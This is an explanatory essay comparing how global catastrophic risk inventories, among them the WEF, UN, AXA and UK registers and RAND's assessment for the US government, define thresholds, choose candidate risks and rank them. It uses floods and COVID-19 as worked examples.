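# How inventories of global catastrophic risk select, group and rank threats, and where they place AI and dependence on digital systems

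## What a global risk inventory is and who makes the main ones

A global risk inventory is a published list of threats that could seriously harm many countries at once, or humanity as a whole. Typical entries include wars, pandemics, financial crises, volcanic eruptions and failures of technology. The makers select threats by a stated or unstated rule, and usually group and rank them. Some lists cover only global catastrophic risks, meaning events that would seriously harm civilisation worldwide, or only existential risks, which in the narrowest sense are risks of human extinction. Others include much less severe threats. National risk registers deal with one country's emergencies, but they belong to the same field because they cover many of the same dangers, often in more detail.

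An inventory records a decision about which dangers deserve attention, and that decision depends a good deal on who makes the list and why. It is not a forecast. The UK government, for instance, presents the scenarios in its register as things to prepare for, not as predictions.

### What the lists are for

The most concrete use of these inventories is emergency planning. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026*, published in July 2026, is the public version of an internal assessment of the most serious risks facing the country. It is meant for people who plan for emergencies, including those in businesses and voluntary organisations. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* explains that nobody can predict exactly how a crisis will unfold, so planners prepare for the consequences that many crises share, such as the loss of essential services, and keep stockpiles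 and response teams that would be useful in any of them. The government also updates the register with lessons from events abroad. For example, it revised its entry on a national power outage after a voltage surge cut power across Spain and Portugal in 2025.

Other inventories aim to influence what leaders talk about. The World Economic Forum, the foundation that hosts the annual Davos meeting, wants its report to help decision-makers balance current crises against longer-term priorities. The first edition of the United Nations' *Global Risk Report*, which used data from 2024, made a more explicit case for this kind of exercise, arguing that technical assessments matter but perceptions determine whether a policy response finds support. According to allAfrica's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* (2026), the UN's 2026 report warns that some environmental risks fell down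 the list because they had become less visible, not less dangerous. A survey of this sort therefore measures how much attention risks get and probably also affects it, and issues that get less attention often lose funding as well.

Insurers have a commercial reason to look ahead. The stated aims of AXA's *Future Risks Report* (2026) are to improve understanding of emerging risks and the links between them, and to inform strategies for prevention and protection. Ipsos, the polling company that ran the survey, describes how an insurer might use the results in its summary, *AXA Future Risks Report 2026*. According to the summary, longer lives, falling birth rates and changing families call for a rethink of health cover, savings, retirement and the transfer of wealth between generations. This commercial interest doesn't make the survey unreliable, but it helps to explain why demographic change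 gets so much space in the report.

Governments and researchers also use inventories to decide where money and effort should go. RAND, an American research organisation, designed a method to help the US Department of Homeland Security identify the greatest risks to the country and set priorities. The method is public, but RAND put the summaries of individual threats in a companion volume that the general public cannot read. The UK government also leaves some highly sensitive matters out of the published version of its register. Scholars more often use their inventories to argue about which dangers deserve further study.

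### The basic vocabulary, with a flood as the example

Most inventories rely on a handful of terms from disaster planning, and a river flood is enough to explain them.

The **hazard** is the thing that can cause harm, in this case water coming over the banks. **Exposure** means who or what is in its way. A flood in an empty valley involves a hazard but no exposure, so for most purposes it poses no risk. The Environment Agency, the public body responsible for flood risk in England, estimates that 6.3 million properties there are at risk of flooding. The UK government expects that this could rise to 8 million by 2050 because of climate change. **Vulnerability** means how easily those in the way come to harm. Neighbours on the same street have the same exposure, but a tenant may have no right to fit a door barrier or raise the power sockets, and someone who is old, poor or unable to move easily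 will find it harder to get out.

**Likelihood** is the chance that the event happens within a stated period, so readers need to know the periods two inventories use before comparing their likelihoods. If a river has a 1% chance of flooding in any one year, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of at least one flood is about 4.9% over five years and about 9.6% over ten. The UK government looks five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards but only two for malicious acts such as terrorism, because it judges that malicious threats change faster.

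**Severity** is how bad the event would be. The UK government calls it impact and considers seven dimensions, among them human welfare, essential services, the economy and the environment. In its scenario for river flooding, a flood lasts two weeks in a large urban area and leaves people without services such as electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. The World Economic Forum asks how severely an event would affect populations, the economy or environmental resources on a global scale.

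One common way to combine likelihood and severity is to multiply them. A flood with a 10% yearly chance of causing £1 million of damage has an average cost of £100,000 a year. So does a flood with a 0.1% yearly chance of causing £100 million. Yet a town could pay for the first out of its ordinary budget and might never recover from the second. Much of the interest in catastrophic risk comes from cases like the second, where the average does not show the outcome people most need to avoid.

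### Four ways of making a list

The main inventories fall into four families, according to how their makers arrive at the result.

*Perception surveys* rank risks by what respondents think, rather than by how often an event has happened or how much damage a model predicts. The best known is the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, which builds on two decades of annual surveys. Between 12 August and 22 September 2025, the Forum surveyed people in academia, business, government, international organisations and civil society. It received 1,564 responses and used 1,302 after removing duplicates and very hasty or empty ones. Respondents judged 33 risks that the Forum had chosen beforehand. A separate survey asked more than 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies about threats to their own countries.

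The United Nations used a similar approach, surveying 1,300 respondents in 155 countries about 28 risks. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN survey shows rising fears of major war* (2026), the UN collected responses between 19 February and 24 April 2026 and published the report, the second in the series, on 15 September. The rankings "measure perceptions of risk", according to the report. Besides likelihood and severity, the survey covered how soon each risk might materialise, whether international bodies are prepared for it, and which factors make a good response easier or harder, according to Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026).

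AXA's survey is larger and asks two groups. Ipsos asked 4,345 experts in 62 countries and regions, and 24,000 members of the public in 19 countries, about 20 risks over the next five to ten years. The 2025 edition describes the expert panel as insurance specialists, some of them AXA employees (AXA, 2025). They know a great deal about claims and losses, but there is no particular reason to expect them to know much about viruses or nuclear weapons. The Forum's respondents are a broader mix, so when the two surveys disagree, the cause may be who answered rather than a change in the world.

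*Government scenario assessments* start from a specific account of what could go wrong. In the leading example, the UK register, officials write a reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk, meaning the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely extremes. They then judge how likely that scenario is and how much harm it would do. According to the UK government's *Risk assessment methodology* for the 2023 edition, each risk has an owner, usually a department, responsible for assessing it. Panels from industry, local bodies, charities and universities then challenge the results. This process makes the entries more precise than a survey can be, but a department's view of its own risk still rests on judgement, and outsiders cannot check the parts that remain secret.

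The register covers acute risks, which are time-bound events, such as a fire or a flood, that call for an emergency response. A companion list, the UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), has 26 entries and covers slower problems that wear down security or prosperity over many years. The *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), from the UK's public health agency, UKHSA, applies a similar scenario approach to the narrower subject of threats to health.

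*Commissioned and screened hazard assessments* rest on a review of the scientific evidence. An example is *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), which RAND produced for the US government. A 2022 law required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk, and their agencies commissioned it from the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, which RAND runs. The assessment covers six threats: artificial intelligence, asteroid and comet impacts, sudden and severe changes to the climate, nuclear war, severe pandemics, and supervolcanoes. Congress had named these six, as a commentary published by AEI, a Washington think tank, points out, so their inclusion reflects lawmakers' concerns rather than the researchers' findings. RAND describes each threat's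 causes and uncertainties, estimates its likelihood and consequences where the evidence allows, and judges whether the risk will change over the next decade.

In 2023, the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council, a global body of scientific organisations, screened a long catalogue of hazards of every size for those that could escalate into a global catastrophe.

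*Scholarly lists* come from individual researchers or small groups who are not working for a client. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord reviewed the main candidates for existential catastrophe and estimated rough probabilities for most of them. Rumtin Sepasspour, who works on policy for catastrophic risk, produced a list in 2023. In 2024, a group of researchers produced a horizon scan, a structured exercise in which participants propose emerging threats and then narrow them down together. These lists can include dangers that a government would find too remote or too embarrassing to publish, but they depend heavily on the interests of a few people.

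Foundations that commission expert writers resemble this last family. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2020* (2020) covered eight dangers, from nuclear warfare to artificial intelligence. A World Academy of Art and Science comparison of risk reports gives five headings for the December 2025 edition, in which artificial intelligence appears more narrowly, as AI in military decision-making. The same comparison includes the political consultancy Eurasia Group, whose annual list is based on its analysts' judgement and fits none of the four families very well.

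The table sets seven institutional inventories side by side.

| Publisher | Latest edition | Purpose | Method | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum | January 2026 | Help decision-makers balance current crises and longer-term priorities | Survey of about 1,300 experts | 33 |
| United Nations | September 2026 | Inform joint action on global risks | Survey of 1,300 stakeholders in 155 countries | 28 |
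| AXA | October 2026 | Shed light on emerging risks and guide prevention and protection | Survey of 4,345 experts and 24,000 members of the public | 20 |
| UK government, National Risk Register | July 2026 | Emergency planning | Scenarios that departments assess and outside experts challenge | 95 (87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios) |
| UK government, Chronic risks analysis | July 2025 | Planning for medium- and long-term risks | Separate government assessment | 26 |
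| Willis and colleagues, for the US government | 2024 | Meet a legal requirement for an assessment | Review of the evidence on each threat | 6 |
| Global Challenges Foundation | December 2025 | Risk analysis and policy recommendations | Chapters by expert contributors | 8 in the 2020 edition |

The totals in the last column depend on how each inventory groups risks, so they don't measure how many dangers the world faces. The UK government lists tidal, river and surface-water flooding as three separate risks, while the American assessment treats natural pandemics and those that arise from synthetic biology as one. Totals also change for editorial reasons. AXA's survey tested 25 risks in 2025, according to Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2025*, and 20 in 2026, even though the 2026 list added social fragmentation.

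### Five steps in making an inventory

Everyone who makes one of these lists has to set a threshold, collect candidate risks, cut some, group the rest and score them, however different the results look.

The threshold is how bad an event must be to count. A flood that puts much of a large English city under water is serious enough for the UK register, which covers risks with a substantial national impact, but it is far too small to count as a global catastrophe. Once the makers have set a threshold, they can take candidate risks from older reports, experts or an existing catalogue. For the first edition of its inventory, the United Nations compiled over 100 possible risks by reviewing more than 40 risk reports and consulting national and international institutions. The team then reviewed the risks case by case and cut them to 28.

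The compilers next group the risks. The UN sorts its risks into political, technological, economic, environmental and societal groups. The UK government used nine themes in its 2023 register and acknowledged that several risks could go under more than one. Readers notice the scoring step most, because it produces the rankings. The UK government places each acute risk on a grid of likelihood and impact, and the Forum averages its respondents' severity ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

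Different people may carry out different steps. In the American case, Congress chose which threats to include before the researchers began. The Forum's respondents could suggest risks they thought were missing, but they scored a list that others had already written. A ranking can therefore reflect the views of a thousand people or more, even though a much smaller group chose the risks they ranked.

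## What counts as a global catastrophic risk

The makers of an inventory must first decide how much harm a threat must be able to cause to be included, and most state this threshold in words rather than numbers. The World Economic Forum defines a global risk as a possible event or condition that "would negatively impact a significant proportion of global GDP, population or natural resources". It does not say what proportion is significant. Harm to any one of the three is enough, so a risk that kills nobody can qualify if it does enough economic damage.

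The United Nations, more cautious still, declined to endorse any single definition of global risk in the questionnaire for its first survey. Its working definition was an uncertain event or condition with a significant negative impact on "a large portion of humanity and ecosystems". Taken literally, the "and" would rule out a global financial crisis, which does little direct harm to ecosystems, yet the survey includes one. Few respondents are likely to have read the definition that strictly, because the questions about timing and likelihood mention only humanity.

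The U.S. Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, now part of Title 6 (*Domestic Security*) of the U.S. Code, defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". An earlier bill had the words "harm, set back, or destroy", but the change probably matters little, since anything that destroys civilisation also harms it. The Act defines an existential risk as the potential for human extinction. Its separate definition of catastrophic threats also covers the systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure.

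The UK's National Risk Register uses a national threshold. According to the UK government's *About the National Risk Register*, which describes an earlier edition, a risk enters the register if it would have a substantial impact on the country's safety, security or critical systems. In the register, "catastrophic" is the top score on a five-point scale of harm to the UK. In 2026 the UK government gave that score to a failure of water infrastructure that leaves people without drinking water. Such a failure would not meet any of the global definitions.

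### Thresholds with numbers

Nick Bostrom, the founding director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Milan Ćirković gave the best-known figures for what counts as a global catastrophe in their 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. They would include a disaster that killed 10 million people or caused $10 trillion of economic damage, even if some region of the world escaped unharmed. They would exclude one that killed 10,000 people or caused $10 billion of damage, such as a major earthquake.

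Bostrom and Ćirković meant these as two clear cases with a grey area between them, and saw no need for an exact cut-off. Later writers have tended to treat the upper case as the threshold. Seth Baum (2009), reviewing the book for the journal *Risk Analysis*, gave the definition as roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damages or more. A later paper for the UN disaster-risk office, which Willis and colleagues discuss, omits the "roughly". A disaster that kills 2 million people falls in the grey area of the original definition but fails to meet the later one. The dollar figure also gets easier to reach as prices rise and the world economy grows. Ten trillion dollars was about a sixth of annual world output in 2008 and is less than a tenth now.

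Some researchers set the bar much higher. In a passage that the researcher Roger Pielke Jr. quotes in his newsletter, Willis and colleagues cite a definition of catastrophic health risk from climate change as an event that kills 25% of the population, or about 2 billion people worldwide. They call this a very high bar, about ten times the mortality of the 1918 influenza pandemic, and conclude that climate change would not reach it even with a century of deaths added together. Pielke cites the passage to support his view that climate change is not an existential risk. Even if he is right, climate change could still be a global catastrophe by the 2008 figures, because a century of additional deaths from heat, floods and hunger could plausibly exceed 10 million.

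Existential risk has competing definitions too. Congress limited the term to extinction. Bostrom's older definition also covers any outcome that would permanently and drastically curtail the potential of intelligent life from Earth, and one of his examples is a misguided world government. Such a government might leave billions of people alive, so it would not be an existential catastrophe under American law. Definitions of extinction also vary. Willis and colleagues note that some research treats humanity as extinct once the population drops below a certain level, such as 5,000 people.

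### Testing the definitions on COVID-19

COVID-19 makes a good test because it was recent, global and closely studied, although its death toll depends on how deaths are counted. Governments have reported about 7 million deaths to the World Health Organization. In May 2022, the WHO estimated that there were 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, with a range from 13.3 million to 16.6 million. Excess deaths are those above the number expected in normal years, including people who died of the virus without a diagnosis and people who could not get treatment for something else. The International Monetary Fund estimated in January 2022 that the pandemic would cost the world about $13.8 trillion in output through 2024, compared with its pre-pandemic forecasts.

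| Definition | Does COVID-19 qualify? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and Ćirković | Yes | Excess deaths and lost output both exceed their upper example |
| World Economic Forum | Almost certainly | It affected most of the world's population, though the Forum sets no figure |
| United Nations | Yes, on the ordinary reading | It harmed a large portion of humanity, but not ecosystems |
| US law: global catastrophic risk | Arguable | It did serious harm worldwide, but civilisation did not collapse |
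| US law: existential risk | No | Humanity was never close to extinction |
| UK register | Yes | It had a substantial national impact |
| Death of 25% of the population | No | It killed about 0.2% of the world's people |

The result for the 2008 figures is less secure than it appears in the table. COVID-19 falls short of 10 million reported deaths, but it passes that threshold on excess deaths, even at the low end of the WHO's range. It also passes on economic loss, the term Bostrom and Ćirković used, which includes goods and services that people never produced. Baum instead wrote of "damages", and COVID-19 caused almost none if that means physical destruction.

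Covid-19 easily meets the Forum's definition if "population" includes everyone who fell ill, lost work or had to stay at home. The case is weaker for deaths or GDP, since world output fell by about 3% in 2020 and people could reasonably disagree about whether that is a significant proportion.

American law gives the least clear answer on whether COVID-19 counts as a catastrophic risk. Willis and colleagues treat the collapse of civilisation as essential to such a risk. By collapse they mean a relatively rapid breakdown of social and political order, usually with mass death, economic decline and the disintegration of government. COVID-19 caused no such collapse, and world output had passed its 2019 level again by 2021. But Congress wrote "harm or set back", and a civilisation can be badly harmed without collapsing. COVID-19 clearly fits the Act's lesser category, the catastrophic incident,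 which covers disasters with extraordinary casualties or severe disruption in an area. Congress also named severe global pandemics among its examples of catastrophic threats, so the American inventory includes them whether or not COVID-19 itself qualifies.

The UK government calls COVID-19 the most significant risk to have occurred in the last few years and puts a future pandemic in its highest impact category. It gives a likelihood of between 5% and 25% for its pandemic scenario, in which up to half the population falls ill.

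### Events, conditions, failures and trends

Numerical thresholds alone aren't enough to decide what belongs on a list. Willis and colleagues point out that cancer kills about 10 million people a year and cardiovascular disease more than 20 million, so both would meet the 2008 figures every year. They infer that people who use those figures have in mind something new that arrives suddenly. This reading would exclude heart disease, but also the gradual harm from climate change.

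Willis and colleagues include slower forms of global harm, even though the Act refers to "events or incidents". They argue that an asteroid could cause a catastrophe very quickly, whereas integrating AI into critical infrastructure could lead to collapse through harms that build up over a long time. The Forum and the UN avoid this problem by counting conditions as well as events as risks. The UN's wording is still a little awkward, because it describes a global risk as uncertain but lets respondents answer that a risk is "currently occurring".

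A failure to act is harder to classify. For its *Global Risks Report 2024* (2024), the World Economic Forum removed three such entries from its list: ineffective multilateral institutions, failure to adapt to climate change, and failure to mitigate it. The Forum explained that it wanted to name the core risk, rather than an exposure or vulnerability that results from what people do or fail to do. By that reasoning, a list that included both a river flood and a missing flood wall would keep only the flood.

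This rule makes sense because a respondent who worried about global warming could previously express the same worry under extreme weather, failed mitigation and failed adaptation, so the list counted one concern several times. But the rule does not fit every entry the Forum removed. Failure to adapt does leave people vulnerable, whereas failure to mitigate makes the hazard itself worse because emissions continue. The Forum also did not apply the rule very strictly. In the same revision it added "inequality or lack of economic opportunity", and inequality is one of the most common reasons why some people suffer more than others in a disaster.

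In the 2023 report, failure to mitigate climate change and failure to adapt to it were first and second in the ten-year ranking. The change removed both options the following year. Respondents could still express concern about extreme weather or critical changes to the Earth's systems, a new entry, but they could no longer use the ranking to say that governments were doing too little.

The United Nations took the other approach in its first survey, which included "Inaction on Climate Change" and "Collapse of Multilateral Institutions". An inventory meant to encourage joint action has good reason to list inaction. Such failures also affect how much harm a hazard does. In his foreword to the UK government's analysis of chronic risks, the minister Pat McFadden wrote that underinvestment in public services and a failure to address inequality had made the impact of COVID-19 worse. A list that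 includes pandemics but not neglected public services leaves out this part of the explanation for the harm.

The World Economic Forum puts trends in a separate category from risks. It defines a **structural force** as a long-term shift in how the main parts of the world system are arranged and related, and names four: climate change, demographic bifurcation (differences in how populations grow, age and move), geostrategic shifts in the balance of power, and technological acceleration. It expects these forces to influence how fast, how far and how widely risks spread. For example, it classifies a warming climate as a structural force but an extreme weather event as a risk.

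The UK government instead separates the **acute risks** in its register from the **chronic risks** in a companion list. The chronic list includes climate change and demographic change, so two of the Forum's four forces count as risks in the UK scheme. It also includes antimicrobial resistance, reliance on global supply chains and the effects of AI.

The two British lists need different methods. An official can estimate the chance of a major fire in the next five years, but estimating the chance that climate change will "happen" makes little sense. The government therefore considers probability-based assessment less effective for chronic risks. Its analysts reviewed the literature, used scenarios and workshops to explore possible futures, and mapped which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect one another. For example, climate change makes severe weather more likely, and antimicrobial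 resistance makes outbreaks of infectious disease more dangerous. Whenever the government updates the register, the departments responsible for acute risks must provide evidence of how chronic risks worsen them. This makes planners less likely to overlook chronic risks, although the register's grid of likelihood and impact still leaves them out.

These choices affect how climate change is classified. The Forum calls it a force, the UK government calls it a chronic risk, and American law treats it as a catastrophic threat if the changes are sudden and severe. The UN's first survey listed it as a failure to act. Much of the difference comes from the institutions' rules about what an entry can be, rather than from disagreement about the climate.

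### How far ahead the lists look

A time horizon can keep a threat off a list, or make it easy to ignore, even when the threat is severe enough to qualify. The table below uses average intervals from Willis and colleagues for two natural hazards. A supereruption, the largest class of volcanic eruption, occurs about once in 15,000 years. An asteroid about 300 metres across, large enough to devastate a country, hits the Earth about once in 100,000 years. The percentages assume a constant yearly chance.

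| Horizon | Where it is used | Chance of a supereruption | Chance of a 300-metre asteroid impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | World Economic Forum | 0.007% | 0.001% |
| 2 years | World Economic Forum; UK register, for malicious acts | 0.01% | 0.002% |
| 5 years | UK register, for accidents and natural hazards | 0.03% | 0.005% |
| 10 years | World Economic Forum; US law, for the forecast of whether risk will rise or fall | 0.07% | 0.01% |
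| 30 years | US law, for estimates of total risk | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 100 years | Toby Ord's *The Precipice* | 0.7% | 0.1% |

The chance of a supereruption over two years is about 1 in 7,500, low enough that a minister might understandably leave it to someone else. The same annual risk adds up to about 1 in 150 over a century, which is high for an event that could damage harvests around the world.

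The U.S. Code requires a comprehensive list of potential catastrophic and existential threats, including those with a very low likelihood, so a threat cannot be left out just because it is unlikely in the next few years. The law also requires a new report every ten years. The British register has a likelihood band for events with less than a 0.2% chance, so it can also include rare risks, but officials leave out the most unlikely extremes when they write each scenario.

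Short horizons also affect slow threats, because most of the harm arrives after the period ends, even though it may be close to certain. The World Economic Forum's longest outlook ends in 2036, before many of the worst effects of warming would occur. The UN's first survey let respondents say that a risk would begin to have a serious effect only after 2050, but its questions about likelihood and severity covered the years up to 2050. A respondent who expected the main harm in 2070 therefore could not rate its severity.

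Longer horizons also have a drawback, because the evidence gets weaker. The geological record gives some basis for a hundred-year estimate of volcanic risk. Nothing comparable exists for nuclear war, where a few leaders can change the danger within days. Willis and colleagues found estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century that ranged from negligible to more than 80%. A hundred-year horizon reflects how serious a threat nuclear war is, but planners couldn't use the resulting estimate with much confidence.

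### The case for and against a vague threshold

A survey can include a wider range of people if its threshold has no number. The United Nations wanted views from governments, universities, businesses and civil society on five continents, and it told respondents they needed no specialised knowledge of any particular risk. Most would have had no idea whether a collapse of social cohesion would cost $10 trillion, so a strict figure would have discouraged some and led others to guess.

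The World Economic Forum keeps the basic concept of each risk broadly the same from one survey to the next so that readers can compare the results. The meaning of a fixed sum of money would slowly change, and each revision to the sum would make earlier years harder to compare. Willis and colleagues also note that the figures of 10 million deaths and $10 trillion do not account for damage to the stability of governments or to people's quality of life, so they use them alongside other measures.

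The main objection to a vague threshold is that it excludes almost nothing. The Forum added shortages of talent and labour to its list in 2023, so respondents had to rate them on the same scale as far more violent dangers. A severe enough shortage could perhaps harm a significant proportion of global GDP, but nobody can check this because the definition gives no figure. A vague threshold doesn't guarantee that ratings from different years are comparable either. If respondents in 2026 have a different idea of "significant" from those in 2016, the standard has changed under the same wording, and nobody would notice.

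This is a serious weakness if the list is meant to set priorities. Bostrom and Ćirković argued for studying global catastrophic risks together partly because attention is scarce and prevention is expensive, so people have to compare dangers. Those comparisons are hard to make when each respondent uses their own threshold.

Their own solution, giving one example that clearly counts and one that clearly doesn't, seems better than either a precise figure or no figure. The Forum or the UN could print two such examples above the first question, and respondents would not need to calculate anything. But the examples would influence the answers. An earthquake and an influenza pandemic might lead people to think of sudden events with a death toll, and give less weight to slow damage or the loss of political freedom.

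## How candidate risks are collected and cut down

Once compilers have decided how bad a threat must be to enter an inventory, they need candidates and a way to reject most of them. Some search widely and filter what they find, while others adopt a nearly finished list from a legislature, an editor or the previous edition. Either way, a threat can drop out for reasons that have little to do with how dangerous it is, for example because nobody had written about it yet or no government department was responsible for it.

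### From more than 100 risks to 28

The United Nations says it took the initial 100 or more candidate risks for its first survey from over 40 well-known risk reports by governments, companies and civil society groups. Researchers at the University of Denver's Pardee Center for International Futures then defined each risk and how it could come about, reviewed the research on its causes and outcomes, estimated how likely it was to occur by 2050, and considered its wider effects.

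To stay on the list, a risk needed a "non-negligible" probability and a significant negative impact on both humanity and ecosystems. The UN also wanted the full list to cover a comprehensive range of dangers. More than 20 specialists, nominated from across the UN system, reviewed the shorter list, and representatives of the UN's five regional commissions verified it. After consultations that ended in February 2024, two committees of senior officials endorsed the final 28 risks.

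The UN also mentions several red-team exercises, in which people look for faults and gaps in someone else's work, but it doesn't say when these took place or what they changed. It doesn't name the 70 or more risks it dropped or merged either, so outsiders cannot check whether it rejected anything important.

One advantage of this procedure is that specialists can keep an unpopular risk on the list. The 28 risks included space-based events, such as solar flares and asteroid impacts, which survey respondents then rated the least important. A popular vote might have removed these events before anyone could score them.

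The first list's main weakness is that it favoured threats already covered in published reports, and institutions can be slow to write about new dangers. In 2020, the researchers Boyd and Wilson searched the UN's digital library for discussions of threats to human survival. According to Existential Crunch's *What could go wrong*, a researcher's online guide to lists of catastrophes, nuclear war accounted for 69% of the explicit mentions they found. Artificial intelligence, synthetic biology and supervolcanic eruptions barely appeared or were missing. The UN reduced this problem by using reports from many kinds of organisation, and AI has an entry among the 28. But well-known risk reports probably draw on one another, so thirty teams that list the same threat may not have identified it independently.

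Approval by senior officials may also affect the list, since the UN answers to its member states. The list includes governments too weak to do their job, the growing influence of criminal and terrorist groups, and the concentration of power through technology, particularly in private companies. No entry is about a government with too much power, although the one on the collapse of the rule of law and massive violations of human rights comes close. Toby Ord, by contrast, counted global authoritarianism among the main threats in *The Precipice*. There is no evidence that a committee removed such an entry, and perhaps none of the earlier reports proposed one.

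A case-by-case review can also leave overlaps in place. The UN defines biorisks as risks from natural, accidental or deliberate disease outbreaks. That seems to cover every pandemic, yet "new pandemic" is a separate entry.

### Ten hazards out of 302

*Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023) describes how the UN disaster-risk office and the International Science Council screened their existing catalogue of 302 hazards for those that could lead to a global catastrophe. The catalogue, which includes a short profile of each hazard, serves disaster planning in general and ranges from pesticides to near-Earth objects. Stauffer and colleagues define a global catastrophe as an event that would kill at least 10% of the world's population or alter humanity's future course, though recovery would still be possible. They acknowledge that the 10% is arbitrary.

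Stauffer and colleagues asked specialists from expert groups linked to the disaster-risk office whether particular hazards could escalate, and used 254 of the responses. Each hazard's agreement score was the percentage of people giving a view who said it could. International armed conflict scored 100% because all 26 said yes, while flash floods scored 49%, with 38 saying yes and 39 saying no. The researchers excluded any hazard with fewer than five responses and kept the ten with the highest scores. They also held an online consultation before the survey and another after it, so that experts could challenge the approach and comment on the results.

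| Type of hazard | Profiles in the catalogue | Hazards among the final ten |
|---|---|---|
| Meteorological and hydrological | 60 | None |
| Extraterrestrial | 9 | None |
| Geological | 35 | Volcanic gases and aerosols |
| Environmental | 24 | None |
| Chemical | 25 | None |
| Biological | 88 | Deadly pandemics; antimicrobial resistance; harmful algal blooms |
| Technological | 53 | Nuclear weapons and the winter they could cause; radioactive substances; breakdowns of infrastructure; dangers from internet-connected devices |
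| Societal | 8 | International armed conflict; environmental degradation from conflict |

Only about 3% of the catalogue survived the cut. But the agreement score measures how far respondents agreed, not how much harm a hazard could do. Harmful algal blooms are the oddest result. Stauffer and colleagues explain that blooms kill fish, poison people who eat contaminated seafood and threaten food supplies, but they don't describe how blooms could kill a tenth of humanity. An asteroid could, and the researchers themselves use an asteroid impact as an example of an event that might cause human extinction. Yet no extraterrestrial hazard reached the final ten. Either too few specialists assessed asteroids, or those who did agreed less than others did about algae.

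The minimum of five responses is also low. Suppose 70% of specialists think a hazard could escalate. If five specialists are chosen at random, there is a 17% chance that all five will say yes, giving the hazard a perfect score. With 26 respondents, the chance falls to about 1 in 10,000. The result for armed conflict is therefore solid, but a hazard that only a handful of people assessed could reach the top by luck.

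The even split on flash floods suggests another difficulty, because it is hard to see how a flash flood could kill 800 million people. Some of the 38 who said yes may have been thinking of a much smaller disaster, or of floods as one event in a longer chain.

Screening hazards one by one works badly for dangers that arise from many hazards combined. None of the 24 environmental hazards made the final ten, and respondents disagreed a good deal about them. Stauffer and colleagues suggest that this may be why respondents named climate change as missing from the catalogue. Climate change makes most environmental hazards worse at the same time, and together they might cause a catastrophe that none would cause alone.

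Respondents also pointed out that AI was missing. The researchers discuss both as drivers of risk, alongside the ten hazards, and suggest that the next revision of the catalogue could take them into account. Two of the most widely discussed global dangers therefore appeared in the results only because the survey let respondents criticise the list.

Stauffer and colleagues intended the ten as examples, not a complete list. They wanted to work out what the worst hazards have in common, such as the ability to spread through several systems and overwhelm the usual emergency response. Governments could then prepare for a hazard with those features even if nobody had named it in advance. A doubtful entry like algal blooms therefore matters less than it would in a list of priorities.

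### Asking scientists directly

In a 2024 horizon scan, Dal Prá and colleagues tried to find threats that older reports and catalogues leave out. Thirty-two scientists submitted global issues that they thought had received too little attention. Existential Crunch, written by one of the 32, reports that they made 96 submissions, an average of three each. The group then cut these to the 15 that a majority considered most important.

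The results are much more specific than the entries in a typical inventory. They include satellites colliding until low orbit becomes unusable, the destruction of a few ports or other hubs that world trade depends on, and a weakening of the ocean's ability to absorb carbon dioxide. Some combine two familiar dangers, as with the use of AI in nuclear weapons systems. A team that works from old reports will find both AI and nuclear weapons, but may list them separately and never consider them in combination.

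A horizon scan should find threats that only one specialist knows about, but requiring majority approval makes this harder, because such a threat has to win over colleagues who may be hearing of it for the first time. A popular subject is more easily approved and may even be selected twice. Two of the 15 are about people losing the ability to tell what is true: one covers the decline of reliable information in general, the other the effect of generative AI. The 81 submissions that dropped out may have included some of the strange ideas that the organisers wanted.

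Readers also can't learn much from the scan about which dangers are worst overall, because the scientists were looking for neglected ones. Nuclear war, for example, has no entry of its own, presumably because it already gets a lot of attention.

Tähtinen and colleagues instead tried to leave out as little as possible in their 2024 study. They examined 1,714 documents, interviewed 54 experts, and identified 153 crises that societies could face. Existential Crunch calls it the most extensive list of its kind. The crises range from pandemics and uncontrolled AI to ageing populations and a lack of broadband. Interviews are a useful supplement to a document search because experts can describe dangers that have not yet appeared in print.

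Because so few candidates are cut, unpopular threats have a good chance of staying on the list, but the list is too long to serve as a set of priorities. No government could prepare separately for 153 crises, and many of them would fall far below any threshold for a global catastrophe. Someone would still have to choose among them and would face the same difficulties. In his 2023 review, Rumtin Sepasspour instead looked for the global catastrophic risks that books and reports mention most often. This gives a short, recognisable list but favours risks that are already well known.

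### Departments, challengers and secrets in the British register

The UK's National Risk Register relies much more on government bodies. The UK government based the 2023 edition on a classified assessment completed the year before. By its account, officials identified risks by consulting experts in Whitehall, the devolved administrations, universities and industry. The department or public body responsible for each risk then assessed it as a specific scenario, written with advice from experts.

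Officials select a representative set of risks rather than every possible one, because planners prepare for consequences that many crises share. They add another scenario for the same risk only if the effects would be substantially different or would require significantly different planning. Coastal, river and surface-water flooding each have their own scenario for this reason.

This rule is sensible for emergency planners and clearer than most, but it can exclude a rare threat because another entry already covers its consequences. The register is therefore not a full account of what might go wrong.

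Expert panels challenge the departments' assessments. Some cover a theme, such as cyber risks, while others examine one type of impact across many risks, such as damage to the environment. Another looks at the effects on vulnerable people. The panels' job is to add or correct information, point out uncertainty, help resolve inconsistent scores, improve explanations of impacts, and identify long-term trends.

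This should catch a department that plays down its own risk, because the panel can compare its scores with those of other departments. The panels are less likely to notice a missing risk, since they start from the material they are given. Experts do contribute earlier, when officials first identify the risks. But if a danger falls between two departments' responsibilities, one of them still has to take it on, and neither has much reason to volunteer for the extra work.

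Classification can also remove a risk. Serious and organised crime appeared in the 2020 register but not in the 2023 edition, although the government estimated that it cost at least £37 billion a year. Officials had redefined it as a chronic risk, and the classified assessment no longer covered chronic risks. Readers who did not know this might have thought the danger had passed.

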